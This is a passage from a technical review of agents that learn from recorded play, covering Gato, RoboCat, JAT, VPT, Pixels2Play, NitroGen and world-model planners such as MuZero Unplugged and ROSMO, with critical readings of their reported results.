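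| Held-out task | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data worked best, then related tasks. Text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Same order, with smaller differences. Text and images alone made results worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D maze | Related tasks were enough to come close to the maximum. Text and images also helped |
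| Atari Boxing | No benefit. The network without pretraining seemed to do best |

Most of the benefit came from related tasks, and only the first two tasks gained further from everything else. In the maze, pretraining on captioned photographs may have helped because the scenes look fairly natural.

Reed and colleagues attribute the failure in Boxing to its screen, which looks very different from the rest of the data. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues later used a value-based agent to show that transfer between Atari games is possible. Gato's result comes from one game, with a smaller network and a different method.

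The best evidence for transfer comes from the robot arm. In under three hours, Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking the blue block on the green one. After training on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. The new task differs from the old one mainly in the colours and shapes of the blocks, so this is transfer between similar tasks.

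A related test in simulation suggests that Gato's other training did little to help it stack blocks. A network pretrained only on stacking did best overall when it had to adapt to new block shapes. Reed and colleagues conclude that Gato may not be using what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

Large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Gato's prompt helps it identify a task it already knows, but there is no evidence that Gato can learn a new one this way. In early tests on new environments, a demonstration in the prompt gave no significant improvement over having no prompt. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the short context window, which often has room for only a small part of an episode.

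### The argument over scale

Gato caused an argument far beyond reinforcement learning. An opinion piece in The Next Web compared it to a console that can store 600 games rather than one game with 600 ways to play it. On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

In the same thread, which The Next Web reprinted, de Freitas wrote that scaling involved making models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, and giving them better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI", he wrote, meaning artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable and versatile as a person. He argued that research on memory was necessary but that "philosophy about symbols" was not.

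The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that last remark might be a response to his own work. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he acknowledged that de Freitas was asking for more than size, but objected that de Freitas's list contained almost nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. He argued that Gato and other new systems still mixed brilliance with bizarre errors, that researchers had known about these errors since 1988, and that success on some problems didn't guarantee success on the rest.

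Marcus also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a position between the two on 17 May. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he saw Gato as a sign of some progress and considered scaling necessary but not sufficient. He thought machines would also have to learn how the world works by observing it, predict the effects of their actions, and use these predictions to plan. He wrote, "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how".

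LeCun's objection applies directly to Gato's design, because Gato's training loss doesn't include predicting what happens next. His claim that such predictions are necessary is harder to assess. Gato did well on hundreds of tasks without them, but it learned by copying experts, some of which had used a learned model.

Gato's experiments give de Freitas some support, since larger networks did better and adapted to new stacking tasks from fewer demonstrations. But the largest network was only 15 times the size of the smallest, and the tests on other new tasks used a single size, so the experiments can't show whether a much larger Gato would learn unfamiliar games quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, in *Scientific American*, makes the more limited criticism that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of its time, and Gato's Atari scores support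 this.

The dispute continued after Gato. Later in 2022 Marcus wrote that de Freitas had never replied to his criticisms, but also that bigger models had kept doing more impressive things. Over three years later, he declared the scaling hypothesis dead in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. By then he was writing about large language models, and neither his verdict nor their progress is much evidence about agents that copy recorded play.

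### RoboCat: fewer domains, more robots

DeepMind's next agent of this kind, RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), used Gato's architecture to control robot arms only, without the games and conversations. It was trained on 240 tasks, such as stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs.

RoboCat receives a picture of the finished task instead of a demonstration, so it can learn from failures. If an arm drops an apple beside the bowl, it has failed at its task, but the recording is still a successful example of how to reach the scene in its last image. Schmidhuber's 2019 method uses the same idea.

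RoboCat can also help produce its own training data:

1. People steer an arm by remote control to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task.
2. The researchers train a copy of RoboCat further on these demonstrations.
3. The copy practises the task on real robots, while another network judges which attempts succeed.
4. The researchers add all the recordings to the original data and train a new RoboCat.

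Bousmalis and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a smaller network. The version trained on both human demonstrations and its own practice did better on all four than the version trained only on the demonstrations. The team completed one full round of the process with the large network, and people decided when each stage began and ended.

In stacking blue on green, an early RoboCat trained on a limited set of tasks succeeded 88% of the time after 500 demonstrations, and Gato succeeded 60% of the time. Both used the same demonstrations, but Gato had not trained on those block shapes beforehand. On an easier stacking test with familiar shapes, the full RoboCat succeeded in 80% of attempts and Gato in 78%.

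The full RoboCat also beat the limited version on the limited version's own tasks, so adding more tasks improved performance on the old ones. Gato, in contrast, played Atari worse than the Atari-only network did, perhaps because its tasks have much less in common than RoboCat's.

Unlike Gato, RoboCat learns to predict images five steps into the future, and Bousmalis and colleagues found that this improved its performance. It makes these predictions without being given the actions it will take in the meantime, so they can't help it compare actions and serve only as extra training.

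### JAT: an open version of Gato

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) describes JAT, an agent about a sixth of Gato's size. Like Gato, JAT copies expert play and handles games, simulated robots, text and images. The researchers released the code, the data, the network and the experts.

The main change is that JAT uses two tokens per step regardless of image size, one for the observation and the latest reward and one for the action. Its 512-token window therefore covers 256 steps. Gallouédec and colleagues put this at 19 times Gato's span in Atari, which implies that Gato's window held about 13 steps of a real game, far fewer than the 46 in the example above.

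Measured against their respective experts, the two agents compare as follows:

| Group | JAT | Gato |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 62.8% | 87.0% |

Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution with this comparison because the experts were different. In the Atari game Asterix, JAT's expert averaged about 3,700 points, while an earlier agent had reached 999,153. A weak expert makes a high percentage easier to reach. Human scores are a more stable reference. JAT beat the average human in 21 of 57 games, and Gato matched or beat it in 23 of 51.

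JAT plays without a demonstration in its prompt. That may explain some of its failures in Meta-World, where all the tasks have the same kinds of observation and action. For example, it never learned the basketball task, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it could not always identify the task.

They also tested whether an agent plays better if it has to predict the next observation, a question that Reed and colleagues had left open. Their loss is

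Loss = κ · (observation loss) + (1 − κ) · (action loss)

On six tasks, including Pong, an agent trained to predict only actions scored 94.5% of expert level. Training it to predict observations as well, with a small weight (κ = 0.005) on that objective, raised the score to 99.1%. At κ = 0.5, the highest value tested, predicting observations interfered with learning the actions.

Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from predicting observations in Decision Transformer. They may have given those predictions too much weight, or their tasks may have been less suited to the method. JAT's result comes from the best of several settings, tested on only six tasks. But RoboCat improved in a similar way, so learning to predict what happens next can probably help a network choose actions, even if it never uses the predictions during play.

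## Agents trained on human play: VPT, Pixels2Play and NitroGen

Most of the agents in the earlier sections copied other artificial agents, whose actions researchers can record automatically. People have recorded far more play, but mostly as web video, which shows the screen without the buttons the player pressed. OpenAI's VPT (2022) infers the button presses from the video. Pixels2Play (January 2026) uses recordings that include the player's key presses. NitroGen, which NVIDIA and several universities presented in 2026, reads the buttons from the controller displays that some players include in their videos.

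All three agents learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded human play. They learn many useful behaviours this way but rarely complete long tasks by copying alone. VPT got its best results after further training with reinforcement learning. There is little evidence that any of the three can play an unfamiliar game without further training.

### Inferring the buttons from the picture

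In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) taught an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent receives the screen image 20 times a second and uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. This makes even simple tasks hard to discover by chance. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about once in a billion billion.

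The team got its training data in four steps:

1. Hired players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including every keypress and mouse movement.
2. The researchers used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept about 70,000 hours, leaving out segments with logos, webcam pictures or other game modes.
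4. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions.

They then trained a transformer with half a billion parameters to predict those actions. The two networks have different information. With o for a frame and a for an action, they learn

Inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

Policy: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Suppose a player stands between a tree and a cave, and in the next frame the view has turned left. The inverse dynamics model can infer from the two frames that the mouse moved left. The policy has only the frames up to the decision, so it has to predict whether the player wants wood or coal. The rules linking mouse movements to the picture are also much simpler than people's varied behavior in Minecraft.

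The inverse dynamics model processes 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds. Baker and colleagues kept only its labels for the middle 64 frames, which have plenty of context on both sides. On recordings not used in training, the model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

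High overall accuracy can hide mistakes on rare but important actions. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the left mouse button, which players need to attack, accounted for less than 1% of the inputs in their original human recordings, so a model could miss many of these clicks and still score well.

A better test of the labels is how well a policy trained on them plays. Baker and colleagues trained policies on labels from several inverse dynamics models. The policies began to craft items once the labelling model had at least 10 hours of training data, and improved little when it had more than 100 hours. At $20 an hour, 100 hours of play would have cost about $2,000.

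Researchers are still studying inverse dynamics. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) reports that in the racing game Trackmania, one of the most useful additions was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

### What the cloned agent can do

The cloned agent chops trees, turns logs into planks, swims, hunts animals and raids villages for items. It can also climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. A skilled player takes about 50 seconds and 970 actions to make one.

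Further training on about 420 hours of people building simple houses raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold and led the agent to make wooden and stone tools. The increase implies about 40 tables an hour, far more than a player needs. The agent was repeatedly copying a common early step, so the count is a poor measure of how well it plays. The stone tools are better evidence of ability, since they take a skilled player 2.3 minutes and about 2,790 actions.

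Some of this ability depended on the web video. Baker and colleagues trained agents on 1 to 70,000 hours of play, then trained each on the house-building recordings. Only the agent trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. It was also larger than the others, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

People press nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the VPT agent often did nothing 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues removed the idle frames from the training data, which increased crafting.

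### What practice in the game added

The cloned agent never made a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a smaller version, with 248 million parameters, by online reinforcement learning. It practised in ten-minute episodes and received rewards for the diamond pickaxe and the items needed to make it, including 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for the diamond pickaxe.

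The starting point made a large difference:

| Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Never collected logs reliably |
| Cloning of web video | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| Cloning of web video, then of early-game video | Made iron tools and sometimes a diamond pickaxe |

Training also penalized the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy. The penalty was proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and shrank as training went on. Without it, the agent got no further than crafting tables. It probably forgot later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while learning to collect wood, because those skills had not yet earned any reward.

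These are the shares of ten-minute episodes in which the best agent and the hired players obtained each item:

| Item | Agent | Hired players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat the players on the first two items and made the pickaxe about a fifth as often. The comparison may favour the agent slightly, because the players had 20 minutes for the task and the table covers only their first ten. The agent had also practised for about 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of game time. Baker and colleagues did each training run only once.

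From cloning, the agent learned skills that random exploration would almost never find. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to combine them into a sequence that it had never completed after cloning alone. The reinforcement learning required playing the real game, whereas Dreamer 4, covered in the next section, practises inside a world model.

### Causal confusion

Pixels2Play covers more than 40 games, including Doom, Quake, racing games and several games on Roblox. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, with the keyboard and mouse actions for every frame. They released the data and four networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The networks receive the last 200 frames, or 10 seconds of play, and can run in real time on a high-end consumer graphics card.

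Less than 1% of the data consists of human corrections, which address the compounding mistakes described in the first section. When a trained agent got stuck, a person took over and steered it back to a normal situation. Yue and colleagues trained the network on the person's actions but not the agent's.

They also studied causal confusion, in which a network bases its action on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. Their example is a driver who must brake for an obstacle. The input includes whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on, which shows that the driver braked in the previous frame. A short recording might look like this:

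| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Brake light | off | off | on | on | on | on |
| Recorded action | drive | brake | brake | brake | brake | drive |

The rule "brake when the light is on" gives the right action in every frame except 2 and 6. If the obstacle stayed for 100 frames, the rule would still fail only twice, so it would be highly accurate on recordings. But an agent that followed it would crash, because the light comes on only after the agent brakes, so the agent would never start braking.

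Yue and colleagues test which cue a network uses by separating the two:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

If the network brakes with 90% probability for the obstacle alone and 10% for the light alone, c is log 9, or about 2.2. If those probabilities are reversed, c is about −2.2. They trained small networks on perfect driving, with three random inputs added as distractions. Networks with more layers learned the right rule faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would solve the problem.

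### Measuring causal confusion in real games

In a real game, researchers can't easily list the right and wrong cues, so Yue and colleagues focused on one likely shortcut, repeating the last action. Pixels2Play receives its own earlier actions, and players often hold a key for many frames, so it can predict the next action fairly well this way.

To measure how much the network depends on the picture, they replaced about half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the recorded actions unchanged. They then calculated the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the change. A network that only repeats earlier actions would score 0.

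Scores generally rose with network size and with the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset of 30 million frames. More data also improved predictions of the players' keypresses. For the largest network, the fitted formula is

Loss = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data. Halving the rest takes about 19 times as much data, because 2^(1/0.2336) ≈ 19.

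The measure supports a narrower conclusion than the title *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* suggests. It shows how strongly the picture affects the action, but not whether the network uses the right part of it. For example, a network that braked in response to a brake light on the screen could score well. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit, and Yue and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the test loss.

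The larger networks don't clearly confirm the toy result about depth either. The 600-million-parameter network has 9 layers, while the 300-million-parameter one has 20.

Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, found a related shortcut in a small agent trained on the Quake recordings from Pixels2Play. When the agent received its previous action as an input, it could get stuck repeating that action. Hiding the input half the time during training reduced the repetition, but the agent still played no better overall than one without the input.

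### "Competitive with human players"

Yue and colleagues describe their best model as "competitive with human players" across a variety of 3D games. Their experiments compare four sizes of the same agent with each other, but not with people.

In one experiment, the agents played two simple games that the team had built, a hovercraft race and a shooting game. In the other, people who didn't know which agent was playing watched 20 clips of each. They counted collisions with walls, shots into the air, missed targets, idling, camera shake and movements that didn't look human. The last column below averages the published scores for the 18 clips from Doom and Quake:

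| Parameters | Hovercraft lap, seconds | Hits scored minus hits taken | Mistakes per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

The larger networks made fewer mistakes, and the raters preferred them. But without clips of human players, nobody can tell whether 4.2 mistakes matches human play. The count is also a poor measure of progress, since an agent that wanders safely around the first room can score well. Each clip lasted at most a minute or two and started from a checkpoint the researchers chose.

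To measure progress directly, Malyshau ran the smallest Pixels2Play network five times on Quake's first level, for two minutes each time. It never finished the level, usually stayed near the start, and once stood still for 34.5 seconds. Five runs are too few for a firm estimate, and the largest network might do better, but the result makes the claim of human-level play harder to accept without a direct comparison.

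Yue and colleagues also tried VPT's approach, training an inverse dynamics model and using it to label about ten times as much web video as they had recordings. They then trained a 600-million-parameter network on both. This network predicted recorded actions better than the original, but raters did not significantly prefer its play. They suspect that video from unrelated games taught it movements that looked odd elsewhere. Pixels2Play also had over four times as much recorded play as VPT's inverse dynamics model, so it may have had less to gain from the labeled video.

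### Reading buttons from on-screen controllers

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that show the player's inputs. Some players, especially those trying to finish games as fast as possible, add a small picture of a gamepad to their videos, with buttons that light up and sticks that move as they play.

The researchers found 71,000 hours of such video and extracted the actions in three steps:

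1. A program compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 controller pictures, finds the gamepad and crops the image around it.
2. A network reads two consecutive frames of the cropped image. It places each stick on an 11 × 11 grid and marks each button as pressed or not. It learned to do this from 8 million artificial examples.
3. A filter keeps only segments with some input in at least half the time steps. This addresses the same problem with inaction that VPT had.

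About 40,000 hours remained, covering more than 1,000 games from 818 video creators. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours, and only 91 games have more than 100 hours each. In a test against real controller recordings, the method got 96% of button states right and explained 84% of the variation in stick positions.

Magne and colleagues covered the gamepad in the videos before training the agent. Otherwise the agent could have learned to read the action from the on-screen controller, which would be useless in a game where none is shown. This is another case of the brake-light problem, but here the researchers knew which cue to remove.

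NitroGen has about 500 million parameters. It takes a single frame and generates the next 16 controller actions together, starting from random numbers and refining them in 16 rounds, instead of predicting one token at a time. It is still trained to copy recorded actions.

### What "up to 52%" measures

The NitroGen benchmark has 30 tasks in ten commercial games: 11 combat tasks, 10 navigation tasks and 9 that each depend on rules specific to one game. Most attempts take a few minutes. The software freezes the game while the network computes, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded.

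Magne and colleagues first tested one network on all ten games, without extra training for any of them. They describe its success rates as non-trivial and found no significant difference between fixed levels, which the network might have memorised, and randomly generated ones. Each game's result comes from 15 attempts, five at each of three tasks. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

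The widely quoted gain of up to 52% comes from another experiment. The researchers removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then trained it further on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and received the same data and computing time for that game. They did this for two games:

| Game and test | Relative gain from earlier training |
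|---|---|
| Game with randomly generated levels, average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: combat | 52% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: navigation | 25% |
| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of data: game-specific tasks | 5% |

The gain is relative, so a rise from 25% to 38% and a rise from 50% to 76% both count as 52%. The test also doesn't show that NitroGen can play a game it has never encountered, since in the combat test it had trained on up to 30 hours of that game. The abstract of Magne and colleagues' June 2026 version makes this clearer by adding that the transfer occurs "when fine-tuned", meaning after further training.

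The pattern across tasks is plausible. Many games have similar combat and movement, so practice in one should help in another, but a game's special rules have to be learned from that game.

### Task length, memory and unfamiliar games

The three agents differ most in how much of the past they can use:

| | VPT | Pixels2Play | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in training | Minecraft | over 40 | over 1,000 |
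| Frames available to the policy | 128 (6.4 seconds), plus stored information from earlier frames | 200 (10 seconds) | 1 |
| Length of tests | 10 minutes with a goal, 60 minutes of free play | up to 2 minutes per clip | usually a few minutes |
| Developers' test on a game left out of training | none | none | after further training on that game |

VPT handles the longest tasks even though its main window covers only a few seconds. Minecraft may make this easier because the carried items shown on screen can indicate the agent's progress. Rewards for intermediate items also guided its reinforcement learning.

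NitroGen has no memory of earlier frames. Magne and colleagues found that adding earlier frames did not help, but they had chosen tasks in which the first frame gives enough information to act. Memory could matter more in a maze, where the agent could use it to track which corridors it had already explored. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that NitroGen reacts only to its short context and can't plan over long periods or follow instructions.

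Ouyang and colleagues tested the released agents on tasks outside their developers' benchmarks. They included Qwen3.5-9B, a general model for text and images, as a comparison:

| Agent | Success on 300 Minecraft tasks | Success in 34 browser games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels2Play, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| NitroGen | 0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.2% | 10.4% |

The Minecraft result is hard to interpret because Pixels2Play and NitroGen were never told the task. An agent can't infer from the screen that it should hunt a bat. Each attempt also lasted at most 50 seconds of game time. Pixels2Play can accept simple text instructions, but it received only images in this test. Its training data included Minecraft, so only the tasks were new to it.

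Results on maps from ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, suggest that Pixels2Play has skills that didn't show up in the Minecraft test. In combat that involves moving around, it scored 0.65 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.43. In precision shooting, it scored −0.54 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23. Pixels2Play had trained on Doom, so its combat score shows some transfer between versions of the same game.

Malyshau also tested NitroGen on Quake's first level. It failed all five attempts, but Malyshau had to translate its gamepad actions into keyboard and mouse controls and left out the jump button. Malyshau's own agent, which trained only on Quake and remembers only the last 0.3 seconds, got much further than either general agent. It reached a descent past the opening rooms in all 40 runs but never finished the level. Training on one game helped with the opening, but copying human players was not enough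 to complete a level that requires a long route, fighting and recovery from mistakes.

### Corrections, practice and scripted teachers

Several agents from late 2026 use less human play and also learn from feedback on their own mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues started with only 16.4 hours of human recordings, then trained their agent by reinforcement learning in 16 artificial games. Its success rate on the Minecraft tasks rose from 10.5% to 38.3%, although Minecraft was not among them. As with VPT, reinforcement learning added much more than imitation had achieved.

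Other teams replace the human players with scripts. For *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote an expert program for each of nine browser games. The programs succeeded in 93% of attempts, partly because they could read information such as enemies' exact positions. The agent has only the screen and its own inputs. It first copies the programs, then plays for itself while the programs supply the correct action in the situations it reaches. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a system that generates both the games and the scripted teachers.

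Scripts can provide unlimited corrections, including in situations that no skilled player would get into. But someone has to write the scripts, which need access to the game's internal state, and commercial games rarely provide it. For those games, video of human play remains the easier source, though its main weakness is that it contains few examples of how to recover from an agent's mistakes.

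## Agents that use a world model on similar recordings

Researchers have also trained agents with world models on much the same recordings of the D4RL robots, the DQN-replay Atari games and the Minecraft play that OpenAI collected for VPT. Trajectory Transformer, MuZero Unplugged and JOWA plan at every move. Dreamer 4 trains inside its world model beforehand and then acts without planning.

Two of the studies switched planning off in an otherwise identical agent, which lowered scores by 5% to 36%. World-model agents sometimes beat Decision Transformer or VPT by a larger margin, but part of that margin comes from learned values, better data or better training.

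### Trajectory Transformer: beam search over predicted movements

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a small GPT-style transformer called Trajectory Transformer on the D4RL robot recordings at about the same time as Chen and colleagues built Decision Transformer. Decision Transformer predicts only actions, while Trajectory Transformer also predicts every sensor reading, the reward and the reward still to come. It rounds each number to one of 100 values and represents it as one token, so a robot with 11 sensor readings and 3 motors would take 11 + 3 + 2 = 16 tokens per step.

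The agent plans with beam search, a procedure that language models use to find likely sentences:

1. The network generates many possible next steps, each with an action, its predicted result and its predicted reward.
2. For each candidate, the program adds the predicted rewards so far to the predicted reward still to come.
3. It keeps the candidates with the highest totals, extends each by another step and repeats.
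4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the search starts again from the new position.

In the treasure hunt from the first section, the first search step from the gate might produce two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Predicted reward still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left turn gets a total of 0 because the only recorded player who took it later fell into the pit. If the search keeps just one candidate, the agent turns right and gets 3 points. If the search keeps both, the next step tries going north after the left turn, for a total of 0, and going south, for a total of 10, so the agent turns left. This works only if the network proposes going south, even though the one recorded player who came from the gate went north.

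The real search keeps 256 candidates and looks 15 steps ahead. It considers only the 20% of action values that the network rates most likely, which makes it less likely to try moves that no recorded player made, such as the jump off the bridge.

These are the averages over the nine standard robot tasks:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, equal number of recorded values in each bin | 78.9 |
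| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer, bins of equal width | 72.6 |
| Cloning | 47.7 |

The better version of Trajectory Transformer beats Decision Transformer on seven of the nine tasks, but by only 4 points on average. The choice of bins makes a bigger difference, about 6 points, nearly all of it from one task, HalfCheetah with medium-expert recordings, where the score rises from 40.8 to 95.0. The comparison with Decision Transformer doesn't isolate the effect of planning, since the two agents also differ in what they predict and how they represent it.

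Planning mattered more in five mazes where a simulated ant is rewarded only at the goal and the agent has to combine parts of different recordings to get there. Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 and scored 0 in four of the five. Janner and colleagues replaced their network's estimate of future reward with values from implicit Q-learning. A policy based on those values alone averaged 63.2, and beam search guided by them averaged 84.0. Learned values therefore account for about 51 points of the lead over Decision Transformer, and searching with the transformer accounts for another 21. In the treasure hunt, a learned value would immediately give the left turn a total of 10, so even a search that keeps only one candidate would find the best route.

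Searching for a single action can take several seconds when the context window is long, which is too slow to control most robots in real time. Janner and colleagues report that a smaller search often works just as well, but Decision Transformer needs only one pass through the network to choose an action.

### MuZero Unplugged: tree search on recorded Atari play

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to learn from recordings alone. MuZero's world model turns the current screen into a list of numbers and predicts how that list changes after each action, rather than predicting the next screen. It also uses the list to predict the reward, the value of the position and the probability of each action.

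MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, p(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, n(a) is how often earlier simulations tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions together. The factor c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and nine simulations have reached a position:

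| Action | Value | Policy's probability | Tries | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.0 |

The next simulation goes right, because one try says little about how good that action is.

The search also provides the training target. If 35 of 50 simulations move right, the policy learns to move right 70% of the time, whatever the recorded player did. As the model improves, the program searches the same recorded positions again and gets better targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this procedure Reanalyse.

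The comparison used 46 Atari games, with 200 million recorded frames each and sticky actions on. On a scale where 100% is the score of the DQN agent that made the recordings, MuZero Unplugged reached a median of 265%. Cloning with the same network reached 54%. The best other method, which copied only the recorded actions that a value network rated as good, reached 156%. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat the DQN agent in 44 of the 46 games.

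Schrittwieser and colleagues also separated the effect of search during training from its effect during play. These are median scores for networks that all include a world model:

| How the agent chooses actions | Policy trained to copy recordings | Policy trained on search results |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54.0% | 203.2% |
| Highest predicted value one step ahead | 159.2% | 239.9% |
| Tree search | 169.7% | 265.3% |

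Training on search results raised the policy's score from 54% to 203% even when the agent did not search during play. Tree search during play added another 62 points, and searching only one step ahead was enough to get more than half of that gain.

Among agents that copied recordings and chose the action with the highest value, the median was 92% with no world model, 105% with a model trained to predict one step ahead, and 159% with one trained to predict five. The five-step agent still looked only one step ahead during play, so learning to predict further probably improved the network's internal description of the game.

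A rough comparison with Decision Transformer is possible because Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained on 1% of the data for some games, the same amount that Chen and colleagues used. Converted to human-normalised percentages, the scores are:

| Game | MuZero Unplugged | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 870 | 268 |
| Qbert | 51 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 12 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 13 | 106 |

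MuZero Unplugged scored more than three times as high in three games but lost almost every point in Pong. With ten times as much data, it played Pong well. The two studies used different networks, so planning may not explain all of these differences.

### When one step of look-ahead is enough

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, questioned whether a deep search is worthwhile on fixed recordings. Each predicted step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can build up, and an offline agent can't correct them by playing. If a model had a 5% chance of a serious error at each step, only about 60% of its ten-step predictions would contain no serious errors.

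Their agent, ROSMO, replaces the tree with a single step. For each action a, the model predicts the reward r and the next state s′, and the program calculates the advantage:

A(a) = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

V is the learned value of a state. The program then multiplies the policy's current probability for each action a by e^A(a), where A(a) is the action's advantage, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions start at 50% and have advantages of 1 and −1, the new probabilities are 88% and 12%. This is still planning with a world model, but the value estimates have to account for everything after the first step.

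On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%, again with the DQN agent at 100%. This is a relative improvement of 28%. The "43%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. ROSMO took 1 hour to reach a score of 150%, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours on the same hardware.

Tests on small problems support the explanation that errors build up. Liu and colleagues recorded play in a simple catching game, where the best possible score is 1, and replaced half of the player's choices with random actions. Trained on these recordings, ROSMO scored 0.92 and MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40. MuZero Unplugged also did poorly when it searched deeply, and limiting its search depth recovered much of the lost performance.

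The Atari result is less decisive. ROSMO won in only seven of the 12 games, including a large win in Phoenix, by 21,550 points to 6,104. Unlike MuZero Unplugged, ROSMO has a training term that teaches it to copy good recorded actions. Removing this term made little difference to ROSMO's final scores in tests with plenty of data, so it probably doesn't explain the lead. The term helped much more with 1% of the data.

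A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues had to build their own smaller version of MuZero Unplugged, with 20 simulations per search. The original scored higher than ROSMO in 11 of the 12 games, though it had a much larger network and needed about a week per game on one graphics card. Deep search is therefore not generally harmful. One step of look-ahead seems to be the better choice when the model is inaccurate or computing time is short, and it gets much of the benefit of deep search in other cases.

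### JOWA: planning two steps ahead in 15 games

MuZero Unplugged and ROSMO learn each game separately, while JOWA, Cheng and colleagues' agent from the section on Multi-Game Decision Transformer, plays 15 Atari games with one network. A shared transformer learns to predict the next screen, the reward and whether the game ends. It also learns the value of each action and, like conservative Q-learning, keeps its estimates low for actions that don't appear in the recordings.

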